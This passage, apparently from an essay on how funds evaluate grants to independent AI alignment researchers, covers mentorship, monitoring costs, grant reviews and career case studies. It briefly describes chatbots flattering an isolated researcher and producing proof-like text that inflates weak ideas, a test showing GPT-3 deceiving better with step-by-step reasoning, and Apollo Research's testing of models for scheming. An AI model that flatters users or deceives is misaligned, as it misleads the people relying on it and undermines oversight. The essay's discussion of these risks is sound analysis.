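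Even well-known researchers can get little serious criticism. Wentworth was one of the most widely read independent researchers in the field, yet after four years on natural abstractions he told one commenter that a list of examples was among the most substantive and useful objections he had received. A newcomer with forty readers may therefore get no serious objections.

People disagree about whether independence is the problem. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, Adam Gleave said the structure and mentorship of an organisation had huge advantages. Another participant replied that the founders of today's alignment organisations had no alignment mentors, and that independent researchers now have more support than those founders did. The participant also wanted a minority of researchers to stay free of academic pressures. That last point seems right, but the comparison with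 founders leaves out people who worked alone for three years and founded nothing.

### Chatbots and false breakthroughs

An isolated researcher can now get comments from a chatbot at any hour, but the comments are often too encouraging. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like being told they are right. If Lena asks whether her failed probe might point to a general law of deception, a chatbot may well call the idea promising, supply some notation and suggest a theorem. She asks for a proof and gets something that looks like one. Three weeks later she has forty pages in a vocabulary no one else uses, and she believes she has made a breakthrough.

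A fund manager could easily be fooled too, because this work shows most of the signs of progress. The question has become more precise, there is plenty of output, and Lena can explain what changed her mind, but nobody else has used or criticised the result.

Chatbots can find real faults when asked, as the AI reviewers did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Lena could open a new conversation, present the work as a stranger's, and ask for its most serious error. This is worth ten minutes, though the chatbot may also invent errors. It would be better to reduce the forty pages to one claim that could turn out false, test it on a case the chatbot didn't choose, and send it to someone who knows the subject. The fund manager can ask who has checked the central claim and what they said.

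*The Plan* raises a similar problem with handing alignment research over to AI. It expects human understanding to be the main bottleneck, because people would still have to tell "slop from actual progress".

### Mentors, offices, notes, calls and outside readers

The evidence for the usual remedies is mostly the opinion of people who have tried them. Gleave valued Hubinger's weekly hour with Adam Shimi for its accountability and independent view, but it takes about fifty hours a year of a senior researcher's time, so few grantees can get this kind of help. A mentor who chose the direction may also be slow to see that it has failed.

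Working alongside other people is less demanding. Wentworth estimated that collaborating with Lorell had made him about three times as productive, a large effect even if his estimate was generous. But the two of them took up the image editor together, so a partner who shares the same assumptions doesn't replace a critic.

The closest evidence on shared offices is Habryka's survey of some former AI Safety Camp participants. Some reported very substantial benefits and none had noticed substantial harm, but he was still concerned about the lack of mentoring. A shared office should help most with loneliness and keeping regular hours. Whether it improves the research probably depends on who else works there.

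Eth recommended sharing unfinished work more widely because it brings in feedback and lets people know the research exists. A monthly public note would do this and also leave the dated record that a fund manager needs. But publishing doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will reply. Habryka's ideas for spending a billion dollars included funding researchers who worked mainly on public forums, along with a system of peer evaluation.

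A call halfway through the grant lets the fund manager ask follow-up questions that Lena could avoid in a written note, such as what she expected to have finished by then, what happened instead, and what would make her stop. A named outside reader can judge the technical content, and should be someone who would enjoy finding a mistake. In 2021 the fund asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI to look at a $33,000 grant to an anonymous researcher, and he thought it looked "pretty solid". That check came before payment, but the same arrangement could work in month four.

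### What monitoring costs

Gleave wrote in 2021 that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, and would still weakly favour it at $100. If a monthly note takes two hours and a mid-grant call takes two more with preparation, a grantee spends 26 hours a year on them, worth $1,300 to $2,600 at those prices. For 100 researchers on $60,000 each, that comes to $130,000 to $260,000. If 30 of them would otherwise drift through the second half of the year, wasting $30,000 each, monitoring would have to keep five to nine of them on track to cover its cost, not counting the fund's own time. That seems achievable, though nobody knows the true rate of drift.

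A more serious objection is that researchers will work on whatever looks good in a monthly note. Wentworth makes a similar argument about universities, which he thinks push people to make their work much easier to defend than is good for finding the truth. If he had needed to show the fund a result every month in 2021, he could have kept improving his method for linear systems, which worked, and never returned to the theorem. The same worry motivates Hubinger's "tenure" for proven researchers.

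The fund can avoid some of this by asking for reasoning instead of results. "I spent the month on this idea, it failed, and here is the case that broke it" should count as a completely satisfactory note. It also helps if the outside reader sends comments only to the researcher, so that she can admit she is lost without hurting her chances of renewal. The fund would learn less, but someone could help her before the money ran out.

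One of the critics who wrote out Wentworth's proofs shared Wentworth's dislike of work done only to be defensible, but also warned about people who think constantly about important problems and never produce anything concrete that others can use. A researcher with Wentworth's record can reasonably go a year between conversations, but even three months is probably too long for someone on a first grant with no colleagues and no finished project.

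## What became of funded researchers

After a grant ends, a fund can check whether the grant was a good decision. Few such checks are public. The evidence is mainly one outside review of 23 grants, two surveys of people who were mostly in the field already, and what fund managers and grantees have written about themselves.

### A review of 23 grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) looked at grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two forums for each name and consulted few other people, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He asked whether each grant had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something similarly valuable. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

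| Sempere's rating | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, and Sempere couldn't judge six others. The success rate was 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere at first took a lack of information about a grant as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several people had produced work that was unpublished or just hard to find.

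Sempere published only two of his assessments. One concerned Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he noted that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change. The other assessment concerned a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, which he rated as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account.

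Sempere kept the other assessments private because a harsh or mistaken one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That was considerate, but it means readers can't check his ratings.

Readers drew different conclusions from the same table. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for a hits-based fund. One reader thought the results were so good that the fund must be taking too little risk. Another saw evidence of good calibration, since as many grants had fallen short of expectations as had exceeded them.

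The table can't settle this, because it compares each grant with what people expected of it and leaves out how much good it did. One reader pointed out that a single grant, even one Sempere rated a disappointment, could have produced 99% of the total benefit. A hits-based fund needs a separate category for enormous successes, and should care more about whether any grants belong in it than about the other rows.

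Sempere's most useful observation for evaluators is that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. When a reader asked for more detail, he said that individuals doing research had mostly done well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. He admitted that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed. Only one of the grants was for upskilling, so the review provides almost no evidence about such grants, which later became common.

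The head of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough votes from forum readers, whatever its conclusion. He wanted to avoid paying people to say what the fund wanted to hear. Votes would create a similar problem, though, because reviewers would have a reason to please forum readers.

A later outside review, *Review of past grants*, criticizes EA Funds for publishing its payouts but little about outcomes. Its main example is a $100,000 grant in July 2022 to a small company, Lone Pine Games, for a video game explaining why an AI system might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. This is stronger evidence of failure than a missing research note would be, because a game meant for the public has to be easy to find. But this is a single grant, picked because it looked odd, so it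 doesn't show how often such grants fail.

### Surveys of people who stayed

Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in late 2020, by invitation only, to learn what had drawn them into work on the long-term future and helped them do it. It ran a similar survey in 2023. Respondents were already working on catastrophic risks or fairly likely to do so. Asya Bergal, who now works on the funder's capacity-building team, describes the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. In 2023, 60% of respondents named something her team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

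The Long-Term Future Fund isn't in the published table of common influences, although the table includes some that only five of the 329 respondents named. This may be because stipends usually go to people who have already decided to try alignment research, and people remember what changed their minds better than who funded them. Another possible explanation is that small grants matter less to careers than grantmakers think.

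These surveys can't show how often a grant works, because they didn't start from a list of grantees. Suppose a fund gives 100 people upskilling grants. Three years later, 20 work in the field, and 15 of those 20 call the grant crucial. A survey of people in the field would find that 75% of the former grantees who responded thought the grant crucial, and would miss the 80 who left.

Even people who stayed in the field and are grateful for a grant may not credit it with their whole career. One person Bergal quotes received a career development grant from Bergal's employer, now called Coefficient Giving, and took a fellowship in AI governance. This person would probably have entered the field anyway, but became useful much faster with the help. If the help saved two years out of a thirty-year career, a fund that claims credit for all thirty overstates its effect fifteenfold.

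Funders may become confident in their grants without measuring outcomes. In an update on its movement-building work, a team at Open Philanthropy wrote that it had grown more confident in its past grants because its grantees mostly seemed to be bringing in promising people at a good rate. It had therefore begun to spend less time on evaluation. That might have been the right decision, but the team was itself judging how promising these people were, after indirectly paying to recruit them.

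### What fund managers think they got wrong

Fund managers have been quite open about their mistakes, but mostly those they made in running the fund. In 2023, Bergal took a fair share of the blame for slow and unreliable answers. She also regretted that the fund had published so few detailed reports after she stopped requiring them. She had hoped that managers would write their own, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her active encouragement.

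Bergal was positive about the grants themselves. She named seven that stood out as great, including Miles's videos, the training programme MATS (then called SERI MATS), a forecasting tournament on existential risk, and Manifold Markets, a prediction market. Most of these are projects or organisations. Of the seven, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, comes closest to the fund's typical applicant, a researcher working alone. Bergal named no grants that had gone badly, perhaps for the same reason that Sempere kept his assessments private.

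Rebecca Kagan, who had also managed grants there, left because of other duties after FTX collapsed. She didn't come back because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. She also thought that overworked managers had funded individuals partly because new organisations with large budgets took much longer to evaluate. If so, the fund supported some independent researchers because its managers were short of time, not because they had judged this the best use of the money.

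Linch Zhang wrote *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) after about four months of part-time grantmaking. Like most beginners, he had agonised over individual decisions. He came to think that most borderline grants would turn out only slightly better or worse than the funding bar, so spending more time on them rarely mattered. He also found that approving an excellent application did less good than he had expected, because another funder would probably have paid for it. Most of the remaining benefit was the time he saved grantees and other grantmakers.

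These lessons are plausible, but Zhang says he learned them mostly from senior colleagues and from thinking the problem through, rather than from watching his own grants succeed or fail. After four months, he could hardly have learned them from results. He wrote that grantmakers with bad judgement don't discover this by spending longer on each application. He listed three ways to find out: feedback from senior grantmakers, feedback from other people in the community, and careful analysis of past grants. Both kinds of feedback can pass on a mistake that everybody shares.

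### Jay Bailey's changes of direction

Jay Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years and knew almost no machine learning when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him an upskilling grant. He describes the grant in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. He had asked for 50%, 75% or 100% of his salary as a contractor, and the fund chose 75%, with some extra money for tutoring and computing.

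Bailey had planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20. Tutors helped, and talking to the laboratories where he hoped to work saved him from studying a lot of mathematics he didn't need yet. He had meant to study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in depth. After a couple of months he switched to transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, because he saw the field moving that way. After five months, MATS invited him to Berkeley for two months of research.

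A fund manager who stopped following Bailey at that point would have recorded a success, but in his sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey says that he got little done at MATS. His goal had been to get in, so he had applied to any mentor who might take him. Projects weren't ready when he arrived. He and another participant spent a day or two showing that GPT-3 deceived better when it reasoned step by step, but their mentor asked them not to publish, out of concern that it would help AI development.

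Bailey then decided to study interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. He tried for a second place at MATS, fell behind his teammate in a two-week trial project, and gave up when they split. He realised that this kind of research didn't suit him, but he had already accepted six months' funding to do it. He eventually made himself useful by taking over engineering tasks from his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, who did nearly all the analysis. Near the end of the year the UK government's AI task force, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, hired him to evaluate AI models.

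The upskilling grant looked like a success after five months, a probable failure around the middle of the following year, and a success again by the end of it. The assessment changed because Bailey kept trying things until he found a job that combined the engineering he already knew with the experience of language models he had gained since the grant, not because his work got better or worse. He thinks learning all this would have taken much longer without the money. The fund probably sped up his move into the field, but the second funder paid six months' stipend for research he wasn't suited to.

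Bailey also had a stopping rule: roughly, he would leave the field if he couldn't get a job and twice failed to get funding. Fund managers could ask upskilling grant applicants whether they have a similar rule. Someone who has thought about when to stop is less likely to drift, and applicants can answer in one sentence.

One reader thanked Bailey for an honest account, because people usually see the finished paper and not the failed experiments behind it. Bailey replied that this was why he had written it. But even his account ends with him getting a job. People who tried for a year, ran out of money and went back to engineering have much less reason to write about it on an alignment forum, though their accounts would be the most useful for a fund to read.

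### Marius Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

The small grant to Marius Hobbhahn looks like a clear success. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,103 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside his doctorate in Tübingen, Germany. He went on to co-found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. According to the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, OpenAI and Anthropic have included Apollo's tests in the documents they publish about new models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

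The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, written by the same team of grantmakers, lists Apollo and several papers Hobbhahn wrote with leading researchers under the grant's outcomes, but doesn't claim that the grant caused them. To estimate how much the grant contributed, an evaluator has to consider what Hobbhahn would have done without the $30,103.

He would very probably have stayed in the field without the grant. Bergal includes a summary of his own account, which begins in 2015, when someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university. He took a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. By the time he applied, he had a good record of posts on the Alignment Forum and the support of a highly selective German scholarship foundation. The Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our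 Alumnus* dates his doctorate from 2020 to 2023, so he already had a research post when the grant began.

The idea for Apollo also seems to have come later. In early 2023 Hobbhahn paused his doctorate and joined MATS, where he concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. The grant may have helped him get that far by freeing time from other work to write papers that could have strengthened his MATS application. An evaluator could check this fairly easily by asking him when each collaboration began, what he would have given up without the stipend, and whether the people who admitted him to MATS had read the papers.

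This was an excellent grant if it contributed even slightly to Apollo's existence. If it raised the chance that Apollo would exist by only two percentage points, it was worth making as long as Apollo's value to the field, minus its running costs, is above about $1.5 million, which seems likely. If the grant made no difference to Apollo, the fund still got some good papers for a modest price.

Other organisations can also claim credit for Apollo. Hobbhahn's university trained him. MATS gave him time and the company of other researchers while he settled on his idea, and the ARM Fund lists a $300,000 grant that its team recommended for an earlier round of MATS. Open Philanthropy supported Apollo in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research general support* records a later recommendation of another $2,178,700. If each of them counts Apollo as its own result, Apollo is counted several times across the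 field. An evaluator could extend these claims to the work of independent researchers, since Hobbhahn now gives some of them small grants.

The grant is perhaps better evidence that the fund chose well than that its money made a difference. The managers backed someone who turned out to be unusually capable, a year before Apollo existed. But a fund that always chose such people would still achieve nothing if they would all have done equally well without its money.

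The value of a successful grant also has to be weighed against the cost of all the grants made in search of one. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, including Hobbhahn's. If the fund increased Apollo's chances by two percentage points and its other 326 grants achieved nothing, Apollo would have to be worth over $600 million to justify the total. Nobody thinks the other grants were worthless, but someone would have to review them to find out what they achieved.

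### Why the record misleads

Funds naturally display their successes. When the ARM Fund launched, it showed donors twelve grants that its team had recommended at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), including Hobbhahn's. These grants averaged about $112,000, against roughly $37,000 for the LTFF's 327 grants in 2022 and early 2023. This selection isn't dishonest, since donors want examples, but a donor who reads only that page will overestimate how large the typical grant was and how established its recipient was.

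Some grants are never made public. EA Funds stopped requiring public reports on its grants in 2021, as Bergal announced in "Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees". Between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish a report. They received 16% of the grants and $1.41 million, about 11% of the money recommended.

Bergal thinks the change brought in better applications, and she may well be right. Someone who hasn't told her employer she is leaving has good reason to want privacy. The 52 weren't necessarily more likely to fail than anyone else, but outsiders can't tell whether they were, and they can't follow up on grants they don't know about.

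Later jobs are another poor measure of a research grant's success, though evaluators are tempted to use them because they are easy to look up. Somebody else might have done the same job almost as well, and the grantee's contribution would then be only the difference between them. Somebody who works alone for three years and produces one important idea would also count as a failure. Jobs are a reasonable measure for an upskilling grant, but someone has to read the research to judge a research grant. Even then, the verdict can depend on what the fund thinks it paid for, as it did with John Wentworth's grant.

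The most serious gap is that nobody follows rejected applicants, so a fund's count of successful grantees doesn't show how much difference its grants made. Suppose 40 of 100 funded researchers are doing good work three years later. If 35 of 100 equally promising rejected applicants are also doing good work, the grants added about five good researchers. If only 10 are, the grants added about 30.

### Following the people who were turned down

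A fund could learn much more by comparing applicants just above its bar with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, because a small change in the evaluators' mood or the fund's bank balance could have reversed many of the decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund already had the scores it needed for this. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, one manager hoped to use them to answer a related question, whether the fund should rely more on consensus or back anything that a single manager was excited about.

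Before anyone looks at how the applicants turned out, the fund should choose them by score and write down what will count as success and when it will be judged. For example, it might ask whether, three years after the decision, the applicant has produced at least one piece of research that two specialists would recommend to a colleague working on the same subject. Bailey's changing fortunes show why the date matters. A fund that could choose between five months, one year and two years afterwards could pick whichever date gave the result it preferred.

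The specialists shouldn't know who received a grant. An assistant can remove names and acknowledgements from the work before sending it out. In a small field, the specialists will still recognise some of it. They should say when they do, so the fund can check whether the result changes when those cases are excluded.

Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a fund's emails, so the fund should pay them to respond. Paying each of the 80 people in the study $200 would cost $16,000. Having two specialists each spend two hours on each person's work, at $150 an hour, would cost another $48,000. The total, $64,000, is less than two average grants.

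A study with 40 people in each group is still small, and even a doubled success rate could be due to chance. Suppose 12 of the 40 funded applicants (30%) and 6 of the 40 rejected ones (15%) succeed. The standard error of the 15-point difference is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40), or about 9.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference, so it runs from −3 to +33 points.

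| Applicants in each group | Successes, funded and rejected | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 and 6 | 15 points | −3 to +33 |
| 120 | 36 and 18 | 15 points | +5 to +25 |
| 400 | 120 and 60 | 15 points | +9 to +21 |

That range is huge in money terms. Forty grants of $40,000 cost $1.6 million, and a 15-point difference means six extra successes, at about $267,000 each. At the top of the interval, each extra success would cost about $121,000, which a fund might consider a bargain, but at the bottom the grants would have produced no extra successes. Even if the true rates are 30% and 15%, a study with 40 people in each group has only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 120 people in each group.

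Applicants the fund can't trace could also easily change the result. If it can't trace five of the rejected applicants and counts them all as failures, but three have done good work, the true rate among the rejected is 22.5% and half of the apparent effect disappears. Funds should therefore use the application form to ask for permission to follow up, while applicants still want to hear from them.

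Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. Suppose 30% of funded people and 10% of unfunded people succeed, and half of the rejected applicants get an equivalent grant from somebody else. Then 20% of the rejected group will succeed, and comparing the two groups will show a difference of 10 points, although a grant raises the chance of success by 20. A fund that wants to know what its own decisions change needs the smaller figure, while the larger one matters more to donors wondering whether the field needs such grants at all. Researchers can estimate both if they record who else funded each applicant.

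The funded group will also have scored slightly higher, so part of any difference may reflect ability. A fund that breaks ties with a random draw avoids this problem and gets a small randomised trial at almost no extra cost. A few funds could do this together and reach 120 applicants in each group within a few years. Lightcone Commons would be a good place to try this, since it already has several evaluators' opinions of each project and most of the old fund's applications, which the Long-Term Future Fund passed on with the applicants' consent.

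A study of borderline applications can't show whether a fund finds exceptional projects. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advises a new grantmaker that most of the value comes from finding or creating projects many times better than the funding bar, rather than from telling apart those close to it. If he is right, a fund could be excellent even if its borderline grants achieve nothing. A fund that discovers this should make fewer such grants and spend the time looking for better applicants.

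A fund could look for hits among its rejections by searching once a year for every person it has turned down and noting anyone who has since done work it would gladly have paid for. At two minutes each, checking the 666 applications that the Long-Term Future Fund declined in the eleven months to March 2024 would take about 22 hours. Most searches would find nothing, and as Sempere learned, that wouldn't prove that the person had produced nothing. But if three rejected applicants turned out to have founded something like Apollo, the fund could reread their applications to see what its managers had missed.
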